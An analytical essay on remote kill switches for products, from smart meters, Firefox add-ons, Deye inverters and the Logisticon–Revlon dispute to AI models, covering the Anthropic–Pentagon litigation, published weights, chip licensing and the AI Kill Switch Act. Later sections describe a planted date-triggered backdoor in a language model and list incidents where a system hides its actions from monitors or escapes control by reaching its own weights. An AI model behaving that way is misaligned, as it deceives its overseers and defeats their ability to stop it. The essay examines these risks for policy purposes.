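A supplier can also require several people or organisations to approve an order. Anderson and Fuloria first considered letting any of Britain's six energy companies take over another's meters, so that a stolen key would not leave a company's customers without power. But an attacker with any one of the six keys could then take over every meter in the country. They therefore suggested requiring two companies, or a company and the regulator, to act together, so that an attacker would need two keys. Joint approval gives little protection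 against a government that can order both key holders to act, and it slows legitimate responses.

A supplier can keep a backup key offline in a vault to overrule a stolen key and help with recovery. Microsoft did this for Windows updates. Somebody still has to decide when to use the backup key, and Anderson and Fuloria suggested that a court should decide at the regulator's request.

Rate limits restrict how many units anyone can affect in a day. The paper suggests that the regulator's equipment might normally allow only a few thousand meters to change hands daily. At 4,000 a day, an attacker would need 1,000 days to take over the meters of a company with four million customers. Recovering the meters would take just as long unless someone could lift the limit in an emergency, and that person would then become a target for the attacker.

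Staged use means sending a command to a small group of units first and watching what happens. It is especially useful against mistakes. Anderson and Fuloria point out that technicians can repair 100 broken routers by hand in a few hours but can't do the same for 8 million meters. However, a supplier that needs to stop a dangerous product has to leave most units running while it watches the first group.

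Some uses of an off switch are unnecessary. During a power shortage, an energy company could raise a household's price from 15p to 150p per unit for two hours instead of cutting off the power. Households with batteries would use them, and those without could still keep the lights on at the higher price. But an attacker could set the price so high that it quickly used up a prepayment customer's credit.

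### Firefox's add-ons in May 2019

A supplier can also disable its customers' products by mistake. Mozilla requires a digital signature on add-ons, the small programs that users install to add features to its Firefox browser. The signatures help keep out malicious add-ons. In 2019 they all depended on one intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May. Almost all add-ons then stopped working for millions of users, according to Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*.

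The add-ons stopped at different times for different users because each browser checked them about every 24 hours on its own schedule, according to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019). Mozilla released its first fix at 2:44 a.m. Pacific time, nearly nine hours after the certificate expired, according to BTW Media. If the checks were spread evenly over the day, a little over a third of browsers would have checked by then.

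Mozilla had known the expiry date for two years and had already generated a replacement certificate. But the team that ran the signing system believed Firefox ignored expiry dates, according to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019). The team was confused because Mozilla had turned off the check for another kind of certificate after an earlier incident. Running the browser with a future date would have revealed the problem, but Mozilla's testers had not done this.

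The fastest way to deliver the fix was a system called Studies, which Mozilla had built for experiments. Browsers contacted it every six hours, and the next-fastest system every 12. But Studies worked only for users who let Mozilla collect data about their browser. Some people had to turn on this data collection to get the fix, and Mozilla later had to clean up data it had not wanted.

New versions of Firefox followed within 48 hours, but Mozilla did not release the last fix, for people using older versions, until 24 May, according to Mozilla's *Expired Certificate*. Mozilla needed six releases and eight versions of a repair add-on, partly because it had tested some early fixes too hastily. Users who had limited Mozilla's access to their browsers, perhaps for good reasons, were harder to help. An operator that disconnects its buses from the manufacturer would also be harder to help if a built-in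 lock went off by mistake.

### Deye's inverters in November 2024

On 15 November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. A message on their screens told owners that they were not allowed to use the inverters there. A photograph of the message shows that it also named Pakistan and Britain. BornCity's blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* says people also reported shutdowns in Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama.

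Deye gave a much more limited account to heise online, for *Photovoltaics*. It said that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all of them in the United States, and that nobody had controlled them remotely. The inverters regularly check whether they are authorised. According to Deye, these had failed the check because they lacked American safety certification, and its contracts barred distributors from selling them there.

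Unnamed sources told Reuters that the inverters had been disabled from China, according to Utility Dive. This may be another account of the same event. BornCity understood that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that the check relied on Deye's servers. If so, Deye could have disabled the inverters by changing a record on a server, without sending a separate command to each one.

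Deye may also have had a commercial motive. The American company Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell inverters made by Deye in the United States, and BornCity relays a report that other sellers had violated this agreement. Sol-Ark said it had no control over what Deye did. According to Deye, the check worked as designed, so the shutdown looks less accidental than the Firefox failure.

No one has published a reliable figure for how many inverters were disabled, and it is unclear how long most owners waited for a repair. One anonymous commenter on BornCity, who owned a house in Costa Rica, claimed to have spent 16 days without power or water before Deye supplied a code. Sol-Ark offered affected owners replacement inverters at a reduced price until the end of December. Owners who took the offer would still have to pay for a second inverter because a distributor had broken a contract they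 had probably never seen.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the US Federal Communications Commission has since added foreign-made power inverters to its list of equipment that poses a national security risk, with possible exemptions. The listing can keep new models out of the country, but it does not disconnect inverters Americans already have.

### How Logisticon shut down Revlon's warehouses

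Suppliers were disabling products over unpaid bills long before smart meters. In 1990, the cosmetics company Revlon was in a dispute with Logisticon, a small Californian firm that had written inventory software for Revlon's warehouses under a $1.2 million contract. Revlon said the software had never worked properly. On 9 October, it told Logisticon it wanted to cancel the contract and would withhold further payments until the faults were fixed.

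In the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon's programmers connected to Revlon's computers by telephone and disabled the software, using the access they needed to develop and test it. A few hours later, Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, sent a fax offering to restore the software once the companies agreed on payment. He wrote that he had been "forced into using the only leverage available", according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990).

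Two distribution centres, in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey, stopped work for three days, and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. The unpaid bill was $180,000. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) puts the delivery delays at $20 million, while Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* reports Revlon's claim that the shutdown kept it from shipping up to $60 million in goods. Revlon probably sold much of the delayed stock later, so neither figure measures its actual loss, but the disruption was still far out of proportion to the bill.

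Logisticon restored the software on 19 October, and Revlon sued three days later. By January 1991 the companies had settled on undisclosed terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revlon Settles Suit With Software House* (1991). It is therefore unknown who paid for the three-day shutdown, and no court decided whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

Gallagher had some reason to feel powerless, since Revlon's annual sales were $3 billion and Logisticon's were less than $20 million. Gitter accepted that a small supplier in a dispute with a much richer customer might have no other leverage, but thought any victory would be short-lived because other customers would stop trusting the supplier.

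### Rules for "electronic self-help"

Self-help is the legal term for enforcing one's rights without going to court. Under the American commercial code that Gitter described, a creditor could take back goods from a buyer who had defaulted, provided the creditor did not breach the peace. Courts had interpreted this rule generously, and in one nineteenth-century case they allowed creditors to recover a piano by posing as piano tuners. The rule was meant to prevent violence, which is unlikely when a supplier disables software by telephone, so it hardly restrained such suppliers. The code also did not make creditors pay for the business a buyer lost.

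Customers had a better argument under federal computer crime law, which prohibits people from exceeding the access they have been given. Revlon had let Logisticon into its computers to work on the software, and Revlon could argue that this permission did not include switching the software off.

Courts reached different results in similar disputes. In 1991, a federal court in Minnesota upheld a supplier's right to deactivate software because the contract allowed it. That year, a Missouri court awarded punitive damages against a programmer who had locked a customer's software to enforce a contract. An Oklahoma court had already stopped a supplier from using a hidden disabling device. *Lessons from some software / support related lawsuits* concludes from the Missouri case that suppliers shouldn't settle disputes by blocking customers' access to their systems and data.

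The *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (UCITA), a model law for US states, proposed clearer limits at the end of the 1990s. Under section 816, a customer had to agree separately to a clause allowing electronic self-help, and the supplier had to give 15 days' notice before using it. The supplier could not go ahead if it knew the shutdown would seriously endanger public health or safety.

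A customer could recover losses such as missed sales if the supplier shut down the software without giving this notice, according to ACC, an association of companies' in-house lawyers. But ACC argued in its paper that 15 days' notice might be too short, because the notice would first have to reach the right lawyer, who would then have to understand the dispute, hire a local firm and get a judge to hear the case.

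Revlon's experience gives some support to both sides. Its lawyers appeared before a judge within hours of filing the lawsuit, so a large company could move quickly. But the judge set the next hearing for 15 November, 24 days later. If Logisticon had sent a 15-day notice on 9 October, it could have shut down the software on 24 October, before that hearing.

UCITA's drafters banned self-help in mass-market transactions in 2000 and removed it from the model law altogether in 2002. Only Maryland and Virginia adopted UCITA, and Maryland's code, as reproduced in PocketLaw's *Remedies Related to Performance*, still has a section called "Limitations on electronic self-help". In most of the country, the outcome of a dispute therefore depends mainly on the contract and older law.

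### Car loans and wrongful shutdowns

Borrowers with starter-interrupt devices in their cars are usually much less able to defend themselves than Revlon was. In August 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued USASF Servicing, an auto loan servicer, alleging that it had wrongfully disabled cars thousands of times, including when borrowers were not in default. The allegations illustrate how an ordinary error in payment records can leave someone without a car.

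A device can also enforce other terms of a contract. Doctorow describes families who went for a walk in the woods and could not restart their cars because they had unknowingly crossed a county line, which their leases prohibited. They were out of mobile phone range and could not call for help.

California has tried to prevent such emergencies when dealers finance the cars they sell. Its rules are compared here with the two sets of rules for goods and software:

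| Rule | Notice | Consent | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial code, as of 1993 | Usually none | The buyer accepts the creditor's claim on the goods | No breach of the peace |
| UCITA before 2002 | 15 days | Separate agreement to a self-help clause | No shutdown that the supplier knows would seriously endanger the public |
| California's car rules | 5 or 10 days, then a final warning at least 48 hours before | Written disclosure at the sale | The driver can restart the car for 24 hours in an emergency |

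California's emergency restart is the most useful of these protections for someone who needs to reach a hospital. It works even if the lender has made a mistake, and the driver doesn't have to persuade anybody first. Some prepayment meters have a similar feature, a button that releases about 20 extra units of electricity when the credit runs out. A permanent override would be harder to offer, because some drivers and householders would use it to avoid paying.

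### Who should pay for the harm?

A customer who is told about a supplier's powers may find it harder to win compensation. Rebecca Crootof argues in *The Internet of Torts* that companies usually escape liability for what they do to connected products. Their contracts exclude it, and the warranties that the law implies for goods may not cover a product that is partly a service. If the contract told the customer that the company might interfere with the product, a court is likely to reject a claim that the interference was wrongful.

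Crootof proposes changing contract law and tort law (which covers compensation for harm outside a contract) so that companies pay for more of the injuries they could have foreseen. A lender that disables a car can foresee that someone may need it in an emergency. If the lender had to pay for resulting injuries, it would have a reason to check its records and warn the driver, even in a state with no specific rule.

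Wider liability would probably also lead lenders to charge risky borrowers more or turn them away. A supplier might hesitate to shut down a dangerous product if it expected every customer who lost work to sue. Liability is therefore easier to justify for shutdowns over missed payments, where the supplier can wait and go to court, than for emergencies.

Gitter preferred that contracts restrict self-help and that suppliers try gentler methods first, such as an on-screen warning that the software will stop if the customer does not pay. He also recommended asking whether the supplier could have foreseen widespread losses. Revlon's suppliers almost certainly foresaw that a warehouse would stop without its inventory system.

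### Notice to customers, notice to thieves

Advance notice can protect customers from attackers as well as from suppliers. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that a meter should tell the household about a planned move to prepayment, then wait 14 days before making the change. If an attacker sent the order to millions of meters, people would start calling their energy companies two weeks before anyone lost power.

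But the same delay would be useless against someone with no right to the product. With 15 days' notice of a lock, the looters of the Melitopol harvesters could have removed the equipment that received the command. Even an honest customer can take advantage of a warning. Gitter pointed out that a customer can keep a copy of disputed software and go on using it, which is why suppliers want to disable it without warning.

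A rule can deal with this by requiring notice in payment disputes, with an exception for emergencies like the one for harmful code in Amazon's Kindle settlement. The exception then becomes an attacker's best target. Anderson and Fuloria saw this problem in the meters. An order to cut power during a shortage might not require 14 days' notice, so an attacker who had stolen the keys could send that order instead.

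## Can a developer disable AI models that run on someone else's machines?

An attacker who steals a supplier's keys can use them only on products that the supplier can reach. AI developers can reach the models on their own servers. But customers also use models on cloud companies' servers, on air-gapped networks (which have no outside connection), and on their own computers if the developer has published the weights. The table applies the five conditions for a working kill switch to these arrangements.

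| | Developer's own servers | Cloud partner's servers | Customer's air-gapped network | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the model | Yes | Through the partner | No | No |
| Identify the right copy or user | Accounts, but not always the people behind them | Mostly from the partner's records | The customer, but not how it uses the model | No |
| Have the order accepted as genuine | Yes | Yes, if the partner cooperates | Only if the customer agrees to act on it | No |
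| Keep the holder from undoing it | Yes, unless someone has copied the weights | Yes, on the same condition, if the partner cooperates | No | No |
| Confirm the result | Yes | From the partner's records | Only if the customer allows an inspection | No |
| Kill switch available | Ending a hosted service | Ending a hosted service | Withdrawal of support | None that reaches existing copies |
| Closest precedent | Starlink terminals | Google Play | The F-35 | Kindles kept offline |

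### Models on the developer's or a partner's servers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it by refusing every request, much as SpaceX stopped serving the Starlink terminals in Russian hands. Stopping the model for only some users is harder. The developer knows which account sent a request but may not know who is using that account. A banned user can also open another account or use another company's product built on the model.

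If the model runs on a cloud partner's servers, the developer has to ask the partner to stop it. App stores divide control similarly. Jon Oberheide could withdraw his test apps from Google's store himself, but only Google could delete them from people's phones. Relying on Amazon delayed the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models by a few hours at most, but Anthropic had a government order to show its partners. A developer acting on its own judgment might find that a partner has promised the model to its customers and wants proof of the danger before stopping it. The two companies' contract could specify who decides.

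Hosting gives a developer control only while the weights stay on those servers, because it can't shut down a stolen copy.

### The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could disable Claude

The best public evidence about closed networks comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through partners' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026.

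Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, wrote in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "backdoors", or secret ways into the system. But nothing in the Pentagon's file, including his memo, explained how Anthropic would do this.

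In April, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that it had no kill switch for Claude and lost access to the model once the military had deployed it, according to Miller and Swift (2026) in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. Axios' *Anthropic* adds that the company also said it could not see what the military did with the model. According to *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a sworn account that Claude ran inside an air-gapped system and that Anthropic could not update it without the Pentagon's knowledge and action.

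In her ruling of 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the Pentagon gets and uses Anthropic's model. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors and has no further part in running it. The deployed model does not change on its own. To alter it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before they let it replace the old one. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't interfere with the model. The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons is only a promise in a contract, and Anthropic can't see whether the Pentagon is keeping it.

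### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic had an interest in saying it had no kill switch, and its own staff supplied the technical evidence. However, the Pentagon could examine its own systems and had a strong reason to show the court any switch it found. The Pentagon had started an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, but did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

The government also changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, he dropped this claim in another declaration and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was not the Pentagon's true concern. They did not claim any evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model, and Lin treated this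 as a concession that the fear was "entirely unfounded".

This is much better evidence than the denials about the F-35, which came from governments and companies that wanted to reassure the public. Here, the customer had alleged that there was a switch, but dropped the allegation when it had to support it in court.

The ruling covers only one developer's access to one customer's systems. Another customer might agree to a connection for maintenance, as Revlon did when it let Logisticon into its warehouse computers. Lin also did not decide whether the cloud platforms' operators could stop Claude Gov. Whoever runs a machine can usually stop the programs on it, so a customer that fears a kill switch has to consider both its cloud provider and the developer.

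### The model the Pentagon will need in three months

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the question of a real-time kill switch. He said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the model the Pentagon was using or the one everyone knew it would need in three months, because "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). If he was right, Anthropic could exert power over the Pentagon by refusing to supply the next model, without disabling the old one.

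Events that spring supported him. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Officials were soon discussing how the government could use it, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. An agency with only an older Claude would still have had a working model, but it would have lacked the newer one it wanted.

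The F-35 is the closest precedent for this kind of dependence, though the pressure on a model's user comes from the progress of rivals and adversaries rather than a shortage of parts. That pressure is weaker if another vendor sells a model that is nearly as good. F-35 customers don't have many other vendors of stealth fighters, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

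A government can also try to stop its own suppliers from withdrawing support. At the same meeting, Hegseth warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. President Trump then gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during that time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A developer would find it much easier to withhold a new model from a foreign customer or a private company than from its own government.

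### Limits that a developer trains into the model

Before delivering a model to a closed network, a developer can train it to refuse certain tasks. These refusals work without a connection, but the developer can't switch them on or off later. The locks in the Polish trains also worked without an outside message, but they stopped the whole train, whereas a trained refusal normally blocks only some uses.

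By the summer, the government's lawyers mainly argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model in the future, meaning one with a hidden flaw. Lin answered that the Pentagon tested every new model with prompts that imitated its intended uses and decided when to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a flaw.

Her answer is reasonable on that record, but such tests can only cover situations the testers think of. In an experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted it, and nobody has reported anything similar in Claude Gov. Still, a developer could in principle build a model that stops working properly on a certain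 date, and a customer might not discover this beforehand. It would resemble the date lock the hackers found in train 31WE-015.

### Why two courts reached different results

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged the designation in two courts. Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that this law was aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on its contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government.

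On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse some tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report).

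Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate", like the words around it, should mean something deceptive or subversive. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced terms the government disliked. The two rulings do not conflict over the remote kill switch, because Lin found that Anthropic had none and the majority in Washington relied on what the company did before delivery.

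The National Law Review article, which advises government contractors, argues more broadly that under this ruling the government could designate a software supplier because it can cut off customers who do not pay, or because it can send out updates. This is the article's interpretation, as the case did not involve such a supplier. If it is correct, companies that want defence contracts have a reason to give up remote control of their products and to be able to prove it, although Anthropic had already given up that control and the ruling still went against it.

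On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

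The Pentagon reacted far more strongly to its fear of a kill switch than the European governments that had bought F-35s did. It ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. It could do so partly because other companies sold AI models.

### Copies of published weights

Anthropic knows who has Claude Gov, but a developer that has published a model's weights may not know who has them. It can delete its own download page and ask other websites to do the same, but existing copies would keep working, like those of an app withdrawn from Google Play. A Kindle owner in 2009 had to stay offline to keep *1984*, but someone who has downloaded a model does not, because the weights include no code that checks for commands from the developer.

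The developer could supply the weights with a program that stops unless it gets a new licence every month. But the weights are a file of numbers, and a user could load them into another program that does not check for a licence. Withdrawing support would also achieve little, since anyone with the skills and computers can continue training a published model. The developer could sue people who break its licence terms, but only if it can find them, and a lawsuit takes far longer than a remote command.

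### How many copies would survive?

Suppose a developer sends a stop order to 1,000 copies of a model. The order reaches 95 per cent of them, and 95 per cent of those stop. If the order reaches a share *r* of *n* copies and a share *c* of those stop, *n*(1 − *rc*) copies keep running. Here, that is 1,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 97.5, or about 98 copies. Fifty of them never received the order, and about 48 received it but did not stop.

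These percentages are invented, and they are very generous for published weights. But even this result might be enough to deter theft. If someone stole 1,000 tractors and the manufacturer locked 902 of them, the thief would have only 98 working machines and might decide that another theft was not worth the risk.

The same result would be a failure if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that person needs only one copy. The developer would have to raise both percentages above 99.9 to bring the expected number of surviving copies below one. The surviving copies would also probably belong disproportionately to people who wanted to misuse the model, since they would have the most reason to disconnect it or alter its software.

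Software also spreads more easily than machinery such as tractors, because its holders can copy it. If the holders of the 98 surviving copies made ten more of each, there would be 1,078 copies, more than before the developer acted.

### Stopping the chips instead

A government that can't find the copies of a model might try to control the chips they run on. If AI chips had licences that needed regular renewal, refusing to renew them would affect any model running on those chips, whether the operator had bought, downloaded or stolen the model.

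However, the refusal would also affect everything else the operator does with that chip, much as Facebook's lunch app stopped working when Apple revoked the company's certificate. An AI developer would have to ask for help from whoever issued the licences, probably the chip maker or a government. These proposals would cover chips already in use only if their owners installed new firmware, which few would do voluntarily. The proposals would not cover ordinary laptops, which can run small models.

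Buyers have already reacted to the possibility of remote shutdown. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited American experts who had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a kill switch.

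Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial and argued against adding them because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, and the Chinese government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so neither side was neutral. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. A supplier may therefore lose sales over a suspected kill switch, even without proof that it exists.

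China had some grounds for concern. In May 2025, Congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to prevent AI chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in Congress that month was more modest. Under it, advanced chips could not be exported without a way of verifying their location, and exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. These measures might help the US government find smuggled chips, but they would not stop the chips from working.

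### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) takes a different approach and puts the duty on companies that offer AI models to others. Lieu (2026), in *AI Kill Switch Act*, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require them to maintain the technical means to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
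- shut the system down.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A large cloud company could therefore be covered as well as the developer. The Secretary would have to revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

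The Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure after a "covered incident". Lieu defines this as one of the following, outside controlled testing:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
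- the system escapes its developer's or operator's control, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission.

Companies would have to report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Any order would have to be proportionate. When writing the general rules, the Secretary would have to consider gentler options, such as slowing the system down or moving its users to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

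A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other means, which is a strength because a supplier's own assurance is weak evidence that a shutdown worked. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to the D.C. Circuit. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

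These rules would be clearer than the ones Anthropic faced in June, when it received little explanation and had no set way to appeal. The bypass that Amazon found would probably not have counted as a covered incident, because nobody publicly claimed that it had caused deaths or large losses, or that the model had escaped control. But the bill would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place, so the government could still use them.

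### What the bill leaves out

The bill contains almost nothing about copies that other people hold. The Secretary would have to consider how developers make their weights available when revising the definitions, but the bill does not specify what should follow. The list of covered incidents includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but not a person stealing them.

The bill also leaves unclear what a developer would have to do about weights it has already published. If "shut down such technology" includes every copy, no developer of a published model could comply, and the bill would in effect prohibit large companies from publishing the weights of their most expensive models. If it includes only copies on the company's own or its partners' servers, the company could comply by shutting those down while thousands of other copies kept running. The second reading seems more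 likely, because the bill defines the companies it covers by the services they offer. A company that published weights but offered no hosted service might not be covered at all.

Claude Gov raises a similar problem because the bill has no exception for models on closed government networks. Anthropic might have to keep a way to shut down a model that the Pentagon insists no supplier should be able to shut down. If the National Law Review article is right about the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon could treat that ability as a supply chain risk. Congress could avoid this by letting the customer control the shutdown switch on its own network.

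The sponsors can still make a reasonable case for the bill. Most of the incidents on the list involve a system that resists control, and many developers keep their models' weights on servers where a shutdown would work. A company that has never built or tested a way to stop its model may lose hours in an emergency. A legal duty would make it prepare, even if the duty did nothing about published models. The switch would also need protection against hijackers, but the bill does not require joint approval or other specific safeguards.

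### Why Britain refused

In September 2026, the British government rejected an emergency switch on the grounds that someone could host a blocked model elsewhere. This is true of models with published weights, because a person in any country can load the weights onto a suitable computer.

This argument is less convincing for models whose weights the developer has kept. Others can host such a model only with the developer's agreement or by stealing the weights. The June suspension showed that a developer could withdraw two of these models worldwide within hours, but both the developer and the government that gave the order were American. Britain could order a data centre on its territory to stop running a model, but a foreign developer could still offer the model from servers abroad.

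A British kill switch might therefore depend on whether foreign developers would obey an order to shut down their models. They might obey to keep their British customers, and Britain could seek their agreement before an emergency. Such an agreement would cover only models that the developers could still stop.
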